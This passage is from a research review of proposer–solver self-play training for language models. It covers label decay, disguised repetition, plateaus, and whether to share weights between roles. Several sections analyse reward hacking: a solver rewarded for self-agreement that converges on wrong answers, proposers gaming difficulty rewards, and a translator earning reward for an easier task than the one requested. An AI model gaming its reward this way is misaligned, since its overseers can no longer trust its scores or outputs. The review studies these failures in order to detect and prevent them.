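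Leaks can also do damage later in training. In one run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 per cent. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.42, compared with 0.67 in the strict run. The same leak did little harm when it was present from the start, so part of this drop may be variation between runs.

### Labels that get worse as problems get harder

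R-Zero doesn't check answers by running Python, so its solver trains on majority-vote labels. Huang and colleagues estimated how many of these labels were correct by comparing them with answers from stronger models, GPT-4o in one analysis and Gemini in another.

| Solver training steps | Labels matching GPT-4o | Labels matching Gemini | Solver's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
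| 30 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 45 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 60 | Not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two analyses give different levels, and both reference models can be wrong on hard questions. But both analyses show a steep decline over the same 30 steps, of 16 points with GPT-4o as the reference and 22 with Gemini.

The labels got worse partly because the proposer was still challenging the solver. The step-15 solver correctly answered 59 per cent of the questions from that stage, but only 47 per cent of those from step 45. As questions get harder, the solver's most common answer, which is used as the label, is less likely to be right. R-Zero's proposer also gets no reward for questions on which all the solver's attempts agree, which discourages questions that produce the unanimous mistakes seen in *Survive or Collapse*.

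Removing R-Zero's data gate, which discards questions with very high or very low agreement, lowered the solver's average from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning. This drop is much milder than the collapse in *Survive or Collapse*, possibly because these runs lasted only 45 steps.

The solver improved until step 45 even though its labels were getting worse, and then declined. Smaller models declined earlier:

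| Model size | Before training | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Label accuracy does not explain why the larger models lasted longer before declining. At each stage, the three model sizes differed in label accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and at step 45 the largest model was at its peak even though its labels were the least accurate. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the only cause of the decline, and probably not the main one. They suggest that a model training only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its own biases.

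### The same problems in new words

R-Zero penalizes its proposer for repetition. It groups similar questions within a batch using BLEU, a score that counts shared sequences of words. Each question then loses reward in proportion to the size of its group, so if a quarter of the batch falls into one group, every question in that group loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the trained proposer was hardly more useful than an untrained one.

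The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds. It also compares only their wording, so the proposer can repeat a problem by describing it differently. For example, one question might ask how many rabbits there are among ten rabbits and chickens with 28 legs in total, and another how many cars there are among ten cars and motorcycles with 28 wheels in total. The questions share few words, but the same two equations solve both.

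In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's questions became more repetitive during training, both within and across rounds, even though the proposer received smaller penalties for repetition. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar earlier ones and labelled 71 per cent of the new questions as duplicates at first and 84 per cent later.

Some of that increase may come from the growing number of earlier questions, since a larger collection is more likely to contain a close match. But the high starting figure suggests that repetition was already common, and the collection's growth can't explain why repetition also rose within rounds.

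To discourage disguised repetition, R-Diverse has a separate model turn each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with generic names in place of objects such as rabbits or cars. A second model converts each program into a list of numbers, and the system compares these lists to judge whether two questions need the same method. It also keeps the useful questions from earlier rounds in a memory bank and penalises new ones that resemble them:

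penalty = ½ × max(0, *s* − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, *m* − 0.25)

Here *s* is the new question's similarity to the closest stored question, and *m* is its average similarity to all of them. A question with *s* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.35 loses 0.25. The first term discourages near-copies, and the second discourages variations in an area the proposer has already covered heavily. The solver also trains on some of the stored questions so it doesn't lose earlier skills as the topics change.

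With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59 to 53 per cent, even though the memory bank kept growing. The solver also improved for longer. After five rounds of R-Diverse, Qwen3-4B averaged 52.6 in mathematics. With R-Zero, the same model had peaked at 49.1 and then fallen to 42.9, almost back to where it started. On Qwen3-8B, R-Diverse reached 56.5 and R-Zero ended at 53.1.

Both changes seem to matter. The smaller model averaged 49.6 without the memory bank and 50.5 without the comparison of solution methods. R-Diverse reduced repetition, but GPT-4o still judged more than half of the questions to be duplicates.

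Li and colleagues also measured how often the current solver correctly answered each new set of questions, using GPT-4o's answers as the key. The rate stayed between 47 and 51 per cent in all five rounds. The curriculum had not settled, though, because the original model's success rate on the same sets fell from 47.5 to 39.0 per cent. The questions had become harder, and the solver had improved at about the same pace.

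Another approach is to limit the words the proposer can use. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) removes 15 or 25 per cent of the proposer's vocabulary, apart from a protected set of tokens, both while the proposer trains and while it writes questions for the solver. When a phrase it often uses is unavailable, the proposer has to write something else. However, it might just replace "rabbits" with "cars" and keep the same equations, so a test of this approach needs to measure variety in solution methods as well as in wording.

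Allowing more topics made little difference in R-Zero. When Huang and colleagues removed the instruction to write only mathematics problems, the average mathematics score rose by about 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by about 0.3 for Qwen3-4B.

### Do the problems stop getting harder?

In Absolute Zero, the proposer and solver apparently kept challenging each other and did not settle on easy problems. Further evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025), which took 800 deduction puzzles from different stages of a training run and gave each one eight times to the trained 7-billion-parameter model and eight times to the original model. Later puzzles had lower solve rates and led to longer answers, especially from the trained model.

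But questions can become harder without requiring deeper reasoning. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found that R-Zero's questions also became harder for a fixed model, though they attribute most of the added difficulty to the questions becoming much longer.

The extra length also distorted a common measure of variety, which counts distinct pairs of neighbouring words. This score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose again as the questions grew longer. The rise was probably due to length rather than more varied mathematics, because longer questions contain more word pairs.

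A run can also stall because the proposer stops supplying enough new problems of suitable difficulty. *Survive or Collapse* describes this in its strictly gated runs. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, while new problems were still arriving. It then learned more slowly from stored problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving. By the late stages, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs qualified for training. Loosening the gate did not help, because most proposals failed on difficulty, not validity.

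Tool-R0's smaller models also reached a plateau. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training from three rounds to five, these models usually peaked around the third, while the model with 3 billion parameters was still improving at the end. The researchers suggest that the smaller models had reached something like a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

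They did not directly test whether the two roles had reached equilibrium. One test would be to freeze the solver after the plateau and keep training the proposer. If the proposer's reward then rose, the roles had not been in equilibrium. The published rewards give some reason to doubt that they were, because the proposer's average difficulty reward levelled off at 0.4 to 0.5, although a problem in the ideal range earns 1. A proposer at equilibrium could earn this little only if it had no way to write more problems in that range. It seems at least as likely that the proposer had limited ability to control difficulty.

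### Is the model running out of ability?

The solver may also stop improving because it has learned most of what it can from its existing abilities. Chae and colleagues tested this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at coding and mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts, but the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew and ended slightly ahead, by a margin that was not statistically significant. Self-play seems mainly to have made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find occasionally.

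They also give a mathematical argument for a limit on what Absolute Zero can learn. It learns only from text the model produces, so if a solution has zero probability at the start, the model will never produce it and training can never reinforce it. The argument is correct, but language models give almost every text some probability, however small.

A second version of the argument covers solutions that are merely very improbable. It limits how much their total probability can grow in one update, but small increases can compound over many updates. Growth of 5 per cent per step would multiply a probability by about 40 billion over 500 steps, as long as it stayed small enough to keep growing at that rate. The argument therefore doesn't establish a practical limit for long runs.

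Results in Lean suggest that a good proposer can help the solver prove theorems that ordinary training leaves unproved. A solver trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never proved 1,346 of the 3,323 target theorems. The solver in Bailey and colleagues' full system eventually proved almost 10 per cent of these. However, it also had about twice as many attempts, and any second run might prove a few theorems that the first had missed, so self-play may not account for the whole gain.

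In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 49.1, but the same starting model reached 52.6 in R-Diverse, which used more varied problems and no human examples. A plateau therefore does not by itself mean that the solver has reached the limit of what it can learn, though model size still seems to affect how long a run keeps improving.

### When the solver's attempts are all alike

A change in the solver can also stop the proposer from learning. Suppose a solver succeeds in half of its attempts overall. If it has an even chance on each theorem, eight attempts at a theorem will usually include both successes and failures. A reward of 1 − *p* for partly solved theorems, where *p* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, will then average almost 0.5. But if the solver always proves half of the theorems and never proves the rest, the proposer earns nothing, even though the solver's average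 success rate is the same.

Bailey and colleagues saw this happen in Lean when they trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same theorem. The solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its attempts are, fell quickly. Most theorems then had a solve rate of either 0 or 1, so the proposer received almost no reward and did not learn. The estimated ceiling was essentially the same as when the solver was trained alone with CISPO.

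When the researchers used their usual rule, which trains the solver only on proofs of the harder theorems, the solver's entropy stayed stable and the proposer kept learning. They suggest that CISPO could also work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Chae and colleagues also found that entropy fell in Absolute Zero, though the proposer's stayed higher than the solver's. In the 3-billion-parameter model, entropy fell less when the proposer's reward did not update the weights. They argue that updates for both roles put twice as much pressure on the same weights. Making the proposer's reward peak at a solve rate of 50 per cent had little effect on entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2 per cent. How the solver trains may therefore matter more for keeping its attempts varied than the exact problem difficulty at which the proposer's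 reward peaks.

### Adding a few human examples

Yu and colleagues tried to prevent both repetition and drift by adding a small number of problems from people. Their system, R-Few, uses 1 or 5 per cent of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions from the web. Each time the proposer writes a question, the system gives it zero to five of these as examples. The system then selects human and proposed questions of medium difficulty to train the solver.

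| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. With 5 per cent of the human questions, the larger model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, a model trained on the whole collection. The smaller model remained well behind. R-Few's questions also stayed steady in length and variety during training, unlike R-Zero's.

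The human examples probably gave the proposer a wider range of questions to imitate and gave the solver questions with more reliable answers. R-Few's lead over R-Zero combines both effects. Showing the examples only to the proposer would measure the first effect separately. Training the proposer still mattered, because without it the larger model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0.

### Is any of this cooperation?

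The strongest candidate for cooperation between the two roles is the collapse in *Survive or Collapse* where the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts and the proposer was rewarded using true answers. By the end, the solver's attempts nearly always agreed, so it received almost the maximum reward while getting almost nothing right. At that solve rate, the proposer would also have received almost the maximum, because the published formula for its reward, unlike Absolute Zero's, has no exception for problems that the solver never gets right.

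The rewards account for this result even if neither role was trying to help the other. The solver received more reward when its answers agreed with each other, and the proposer received more when the solver was wrong. The arrangement was unintended, like the one between agents that learned to approve each other's unchecked work.

A tendency for roles with shared weights to favour each other is an even less likely explanation for the other cases, because R-Zero, R-Diverse, Tool-R0 and the Lean system all keep the proposer and solver in separate models. The two models began as copies, so such a tendency is not impossible, but reward design and loss of variety are simpler explanations. In the Lean runs with CISPO, the proposer received almost no reward, so it gained almost nothing from the stalled curriculum.

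SPICE claims that shared knowledge makes a proposer's questions repetitive. This fits R-Few's results, where outside examples helped. But R-Diverse also delayed the decline without outside questions, so the original model must have had enough knowledge to write more varied problems than R-Zero's reward encouraged.

No experiment has directly tested whether a proposer and solver that have stopped improving depend on being paired with each other. Researchers could test this by swapping the solvers between two such runs that used the same settings and reached similar scores. Both roles' rewards should drop if each pair had settled into its own arrangement, but hardly change if the proposers had run out of new problems. A drop would not prove cooperation, because a proposer that had only adjusted to its solver's level would also lose reward, but the absence of a drop would be strong evidence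 against cooperation.

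## One set of weights or two

Sharing weights may give the proposer better information about where the solver is likely to fail, and it lets training in one role help or harm the other. Exploitation can happen without shared weights, since theorems padded with "or" appeared in a system with separate weights, but sharing could make it more or less likely.

### How one role's training affects the other

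The inner product of two gradients, which CompassPlay uses to compare problems, can also measure how the two roles affect each other. Call the gradient of the proposer's expected reward *g*ₚ and that of the solver's *g*ₛ. If training takes a small step of size *η* along the proposer's gradient, the solver's expected reward changes by approximately

*η*(*g*ₚ · *g*ₛ)

When the product is positive, practice at proposing also improves solving. When it is negative, the roles interfere with each other.

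Suppose a made-up model has only two weights, with *g*ₚ = (3, −1) and *g*ₛ = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −7. A step along the solver's gradient alone would raise the solver's reward by 5*η*. A step along both gradients changes it by 5*η* − 7*η* = −2*η*, so the solver gets worse even though the step includes its own update. The proposer still gains 3*η*, compared with 10*η* if it had trained alone. With separate weights, both roles would get their full gains.

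### Where separate weights did better

The strongest evidence against sharing weights comes from Tool-R0, which normally uses separate weights. Acikgoz and colleagues also ran it with shared weights on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model's average on five tool-use tests was 24.85 before training. It rose to 47.84 with separate weights but only 30.42 with shared weights, so sharing eliminated about three quarters of the gain.

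The shared version also scored 11 points below a solver trained with a separate, frozen proposer, which scored 41.65. Sharing must have done more than cancel the benefit of training the proposer, because that alone should have left the score near 41.65. It must also have either disrupted what the solver learned or made the proposer worse than an untrained one.

Acikgoz and colleagues attribute the damage to conflicting demands. In Go, both players need the same skill, so one set of weights suits both. In tool use, the proposer has to explore many kinds of request, while the solver has to fill in exact arguments. They argue that updates for exploration work against updates for precision, and that the model forgets what it learned in one role while training in the other. The drop in the score fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Tracking *g*ₚ · *g*ₛ during training would be a more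 direct test, since interference should make the product negative.

Huang and colleagues found a smaller difference when they ran R-Zero with one model in both roles. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.6 in mathematics before training.

| Solver training steps | Score, separate weights | Score, shared weights | Correct labels, separate | Correct labels, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 71.0% | 63.4% |
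| 30 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The shared version peaked at step 15 and had lost most of its gain by step 60. Its majority-vote labels were also less accurate at every stage. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that both writes and answers questions becomes overconfident because of its own biases.

That is plausible, but R-Zero's separate models also start as copies of one model, so they begin with the same biases. Harder questions, more ambiguous questions or a weaker solver would also lower label accuracy. Giving each version's questions to the other version's solver would help distinguish these explanations.

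### When practice in one role helps the other

The argument for sharing weights is that skill can pass between the roles. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* supports this with results from OPT-Zero, which shares weights between the roles and trains on optimisation problems written as stories. One test problem asks for the cheapest combination of five foods that meets targets for protein, carbohydrates and calories. The solver has to turn the story into equations and write a program that solves them. Before training, the model allowed at most one portion of each food, which can't meet the targets. After training, it allowed any whole number of portions and found the minimum cost of $32.

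OPT-Zero's proposer does much of the same work as its solver. It writes the equations and a program along with each story, and it earns full reward only if the program finds the correct optimum.

| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.2 |
| Proposer role only | 69.1 |
| Solver role only | 75.1 |
| Both roles | 81.6 |

Training the model only to write problems raised its score at solving them by 12.9 points. The gain was almost 30 points on a test of 111 complex problems and averaged about 10 points on the other five tests. Some of the gain may come from learning the required format, since both roles' prompts require the same labelled fields and the same line of program output. Training only the solver role also made the proposer's programs correct more often.

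These scores are good evidence of transfer, but they don't show whether shared weights work better than separate ones. Training both roles scored 6.5 points higher than training only the solver. Part of that gain could come from better problems, which a proposer with its own weights could also supply.

Transfer between proposing and solving probably depends on how much the two tasks overlap. Absolute Zero's proposer writes a program but has Python compute the output, so it gets less practice at the solver's job. In SOAR, training the proposer did not make it better at solving the hard problems itself.

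Tool-R0's roles overlap too, since its proposer also writes the answer to each task, so overlap doesn't guarantee a benefit. The schedule may explain part of the difference. OPT-Zero alternates between the roles for 15 rounds, with 64 prompts per role in each round, while Tool-R0 has three rounds, with 2,000 examples per role in each. If Tool-R0's shared-weight version kept this schedule, training in each role had much longer to overwrite what the model had learned in the other.

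Model size may also matter. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used one set of weights for both roles in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The proposer writes small interactive programs, called environments, and the solver learns to act in them. The proposer also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward is the difference between the solver's scores with and without the hint. This training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's scores on two tool-use benchmarks by 5.7 and 13.9 points. SPADE also gives the proposer documents and a memory of earlier environments, so the gains can't be credited to shared weights alone. They do count against Acikgoz and colleagues' conclusion that separate weights are essential for stable training on such tasks.

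### A theorem in favour of sharing

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, argue mathematically that sharing weights between roles leaves less room for reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. They train Qwen2.5-7B to translate planning tasks from English into a formal language that a planning program can read. The model plays three roles. The Actor writes the translation, the Judge predicts whether the planning program will find a plan, and the Editor repairs failed translations. The roles share about 95 per cent of the weights, and each has a small set of its own.

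The planning program checks the Actor's translation without comparing it to the original request. If the task is to build a tower of three blocks and the Actor translates it as a tower of two, the program may still find a plan, and the Actor will then earn reward for the wrong task.

The theorem concerns a small change to the weights. Let *J* be the Actor's expected reward and *C* the probability that its translation is correct. Zhang and colleagues define a hacking gradient

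*g* = ∇*J* − *a*∇*C*

where ∇ denotes a gradient and *a* is a positive constant. For a change *d* of length 1, the product *g* · *d* is the increase in reward that better translation doesn't explain.

If the Actor is a separate model with *P* weights, the worst possible change is in the direction of *g*, and the increase equals the length of *g*. The proof treats the entries of *g* as independent random numbers of typical size *σ*, so this length is about *σ*√*P*.

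For the shared model, the proof considers only changes that leave the Judge and the Editor unaffected. It assumes that any change to the shared weights would affect at least one of them. The Actor can then change only its own *h* private weights, so the increase is at most about *σ*√*h*. Because *h* is about 1.67 per cent of the weights, the worst case is about an eighth as large as for a separate Actor.

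### Do the assumptions fit a proposer and a solver?

This proof depends mainly on the restriction on allowed changes, which training does not enforce. An update that raises the Actor's reward can also make the Judge less accurate or more lenient. Later updates may correct the Judge, but nothing prevents the initial change.

The assumption about the shared weights is also hard to satisfy. A full training run involved about 12,000 calls to the planning program. Even if each call supplied a thousand different gradients, they would cover at most 12 million of more than six billion directions. The assumption could still hold in principle because it concerns an average over all possible tasks, but a single run could push back in only a small fraction of directions. Zhang and colleagues also give a version of the bound for *k* unprotected directions, *σ*√(*h* + *k*). If most directions are unprotected,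 sharing the weights gives almost no protection.

Treating the direction of the hacking gradient as random is a further simplification. Weakening a goal is a specific shortcut, and the gradient may point strongly towards it.

Absolute Zero shows that the theorem fits a proposer and a solver poorly. Its two roles differ only in their prompts, so neither has private weights and *h* is zero. Applied literally, with the solver in place of the Judge and Editor, the theorem would imply that the proposer could never learn to game its reward, but only because the theorem excludes every change that affects the solver.

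A solver also gives the proposer less guidance than the Judge gives the Actor. The Judge's score is part of the Actor's reward, and it averaged 0.76 for faithful translations but 0.48 for unfaithful ones that the planning program accepted, so the reward somewhat favored faithful translation. A solver only tries to answer the problems it receives. Training it on scrambled-number puzzles would not make the proposer less likely to write more of them.

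The experiment accompanying the theorem is hard to interpret too. On block-stacking tasks with disguised names, the shared model solved 71 per cent and three separate 7-billion-parameter models solved none. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, but successful reward hacking would have produced a high score, because a task counted as solved if the planning program found a valid plan for the translation. The score of zero suggests that the separate models failed to learn the task at all. The untrained Qwen model solved 43 per cent when it could revise its translations using the planning program's error messages.

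### Why benchmark scores can't settle the question

These comparisons can't show whether a proposer uses information in its own weights, because switching from shared to separate weights also removes interference, doubles the number of weights in training and often alters the schedule. R-Zero updates the solver 15 times and the proposer 5 times in each round. If the single-model version kept these settings, its weights had received 60 updates by solver step 45, 15 of them for writing questions.

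Benchmark scores also combine effects that could cancel out. A proposer might use its knowledge of the solver to teach it, raising the score, or to exploit its weaknesses, lowering the score. Interference between the two roles could hide either effect.

Separate weights don't fully remove the knowledge in question either, because the proposers in R-Zero and Tool-R0 begin as copies of their solvers.

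A cleaner experiment would let the proposer use the solver's weights without changing them. Researchers could build the proposer from the solver's current weights plus a small set of extra weights, and let the proposer's reward update only the extra ones. They could compare it with a second proposer that adds the same number of extra weights to a frozen copy of the original model, so that neither proposer's training would change its solver. If the solver learned more from the proposer built on its current weights, those weights must have helped, but the reason may be that the current model is better at the subject than the original, not that its weights contain information about the solver's weaknesses.

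### Letting two models solve each other's problems

A cross-play test examines the problems more directly. Two models of similar ability, A and B, each write a set of problems, and each then tries to solve both sets. Let *s*(A, B) be the fraction of A's problems that B solves, with the proposer named first. The own-problem effect is

*D* = *s*(A, A) + *s*(B, B) − *s*(A, B) − *s*(B, A)

A negative value means that the proposers write problems that are especially hard for their own weights. A positive value means that their problems favour their own weights. These invented solve rates illustrate the calculation:

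| | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| A's problems | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B's problems | 0.42 | 0.40 |

*D* = 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.45 − 0.42 = −0.17

The subtraction removes differences in how hard the models' problems are and how well the models solve problems. If A writes harder problems than B does, that lowers both *s*(A, A) and *s*(A, B), which have opposite signs in the formula. If B is the better solver, that raises both *s*(B, B) and *s*(A, B), which also have opposite signs. These effects cancel exactly if difficulty and ability are additive. The remainder is the extra effect of solving one's own problems, which averages −8.5 percentage points per model in this example.

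A scores 15 points lower than B on A's problems, and B scores 2 points lower than A on B's problems. The 17-point total doesn't show how much each proposer contributed. If the models do equally well on outside problems, most of the effect comes from A's proposer. If B does 6.5 points better on outside problems, the two proposers contribute equally.

A proposer can learn from reward alone which problems its solver often fails, so a negative *D* would not prove that it had used information in its weights. Researchers should therefore run the test before and after training, with both shared and separate weights. If *D* were close to zero before training and reached −0.17 with shared weights and −0.15 with separate ones, most of the effect would have come from learning through reward.

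Several other influences could produce a similar result:

| Influence | Likely effect on *D* | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Each model writes about the topics it knows best | More positive | Assign both models the same topics and compare results within each topic |
| The answer key repeats the proposer's mistakes | More positive | Mark answers with an independent checker and remove ambiguous problems |
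| The solver finds its own writing style familiar | More positive | Have a third model reword every problem, and test both versions |
| Researchers keep only problems that the proposer's own solver often fails | More negative | Select problems without using either solver's results |
| Almost all problems are trivial or impossible | Closer to zero | Match difficulty using a third model |

Rewording the problems needs care, because unusual wording may be the weakness the proposer has found. If the effect disappears after rewording, the wording mattered, but that alone doesn't show whether the proposer targeted it.

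The models must also differ enough. If A and B are near-copies, the other model's problems will be about as hard for each as its own, and *D* will be close to zero even if both proposers draw on their own weights. Models from different families would give a more sensitive test. Researchers would also need several training runs, because problems from one proposer share its tendencies and so aren't independent evidence about proposers in general.

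Huang and colleagues published a similar test of R-Zero, using different stages of a single run. They gave 200 questions from each of three stages to the solvers from all three stages and graded the answers against GPT-4o's.

| Questions from | Solver at step 15 | Solver at step 30 | Solver at step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 15 | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Step 30 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Step 45 | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

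Treating steps 15 and 45 as models A and B gives *D* = 59.0 + 50.5 − 61.0 − 47.0 = 1.5 percentage points. The other two pairs give 0.5 and 3.5 points. With 200 questions per set, the standard error could be as high as 7 points, so none of these values differs clearly from zero.

The solvers are also closely related, and the questions had passed a filter based on the solver's own answers. Because the proposer and solver had separate weights, the results can't show the effect of sharing weights. A proper cross-play test could use the same method with unrelated models and more questions. With 2,000 questions per proposer, the standard error would be at most about 2 points, small enough to detect an effect as large as the invented one.
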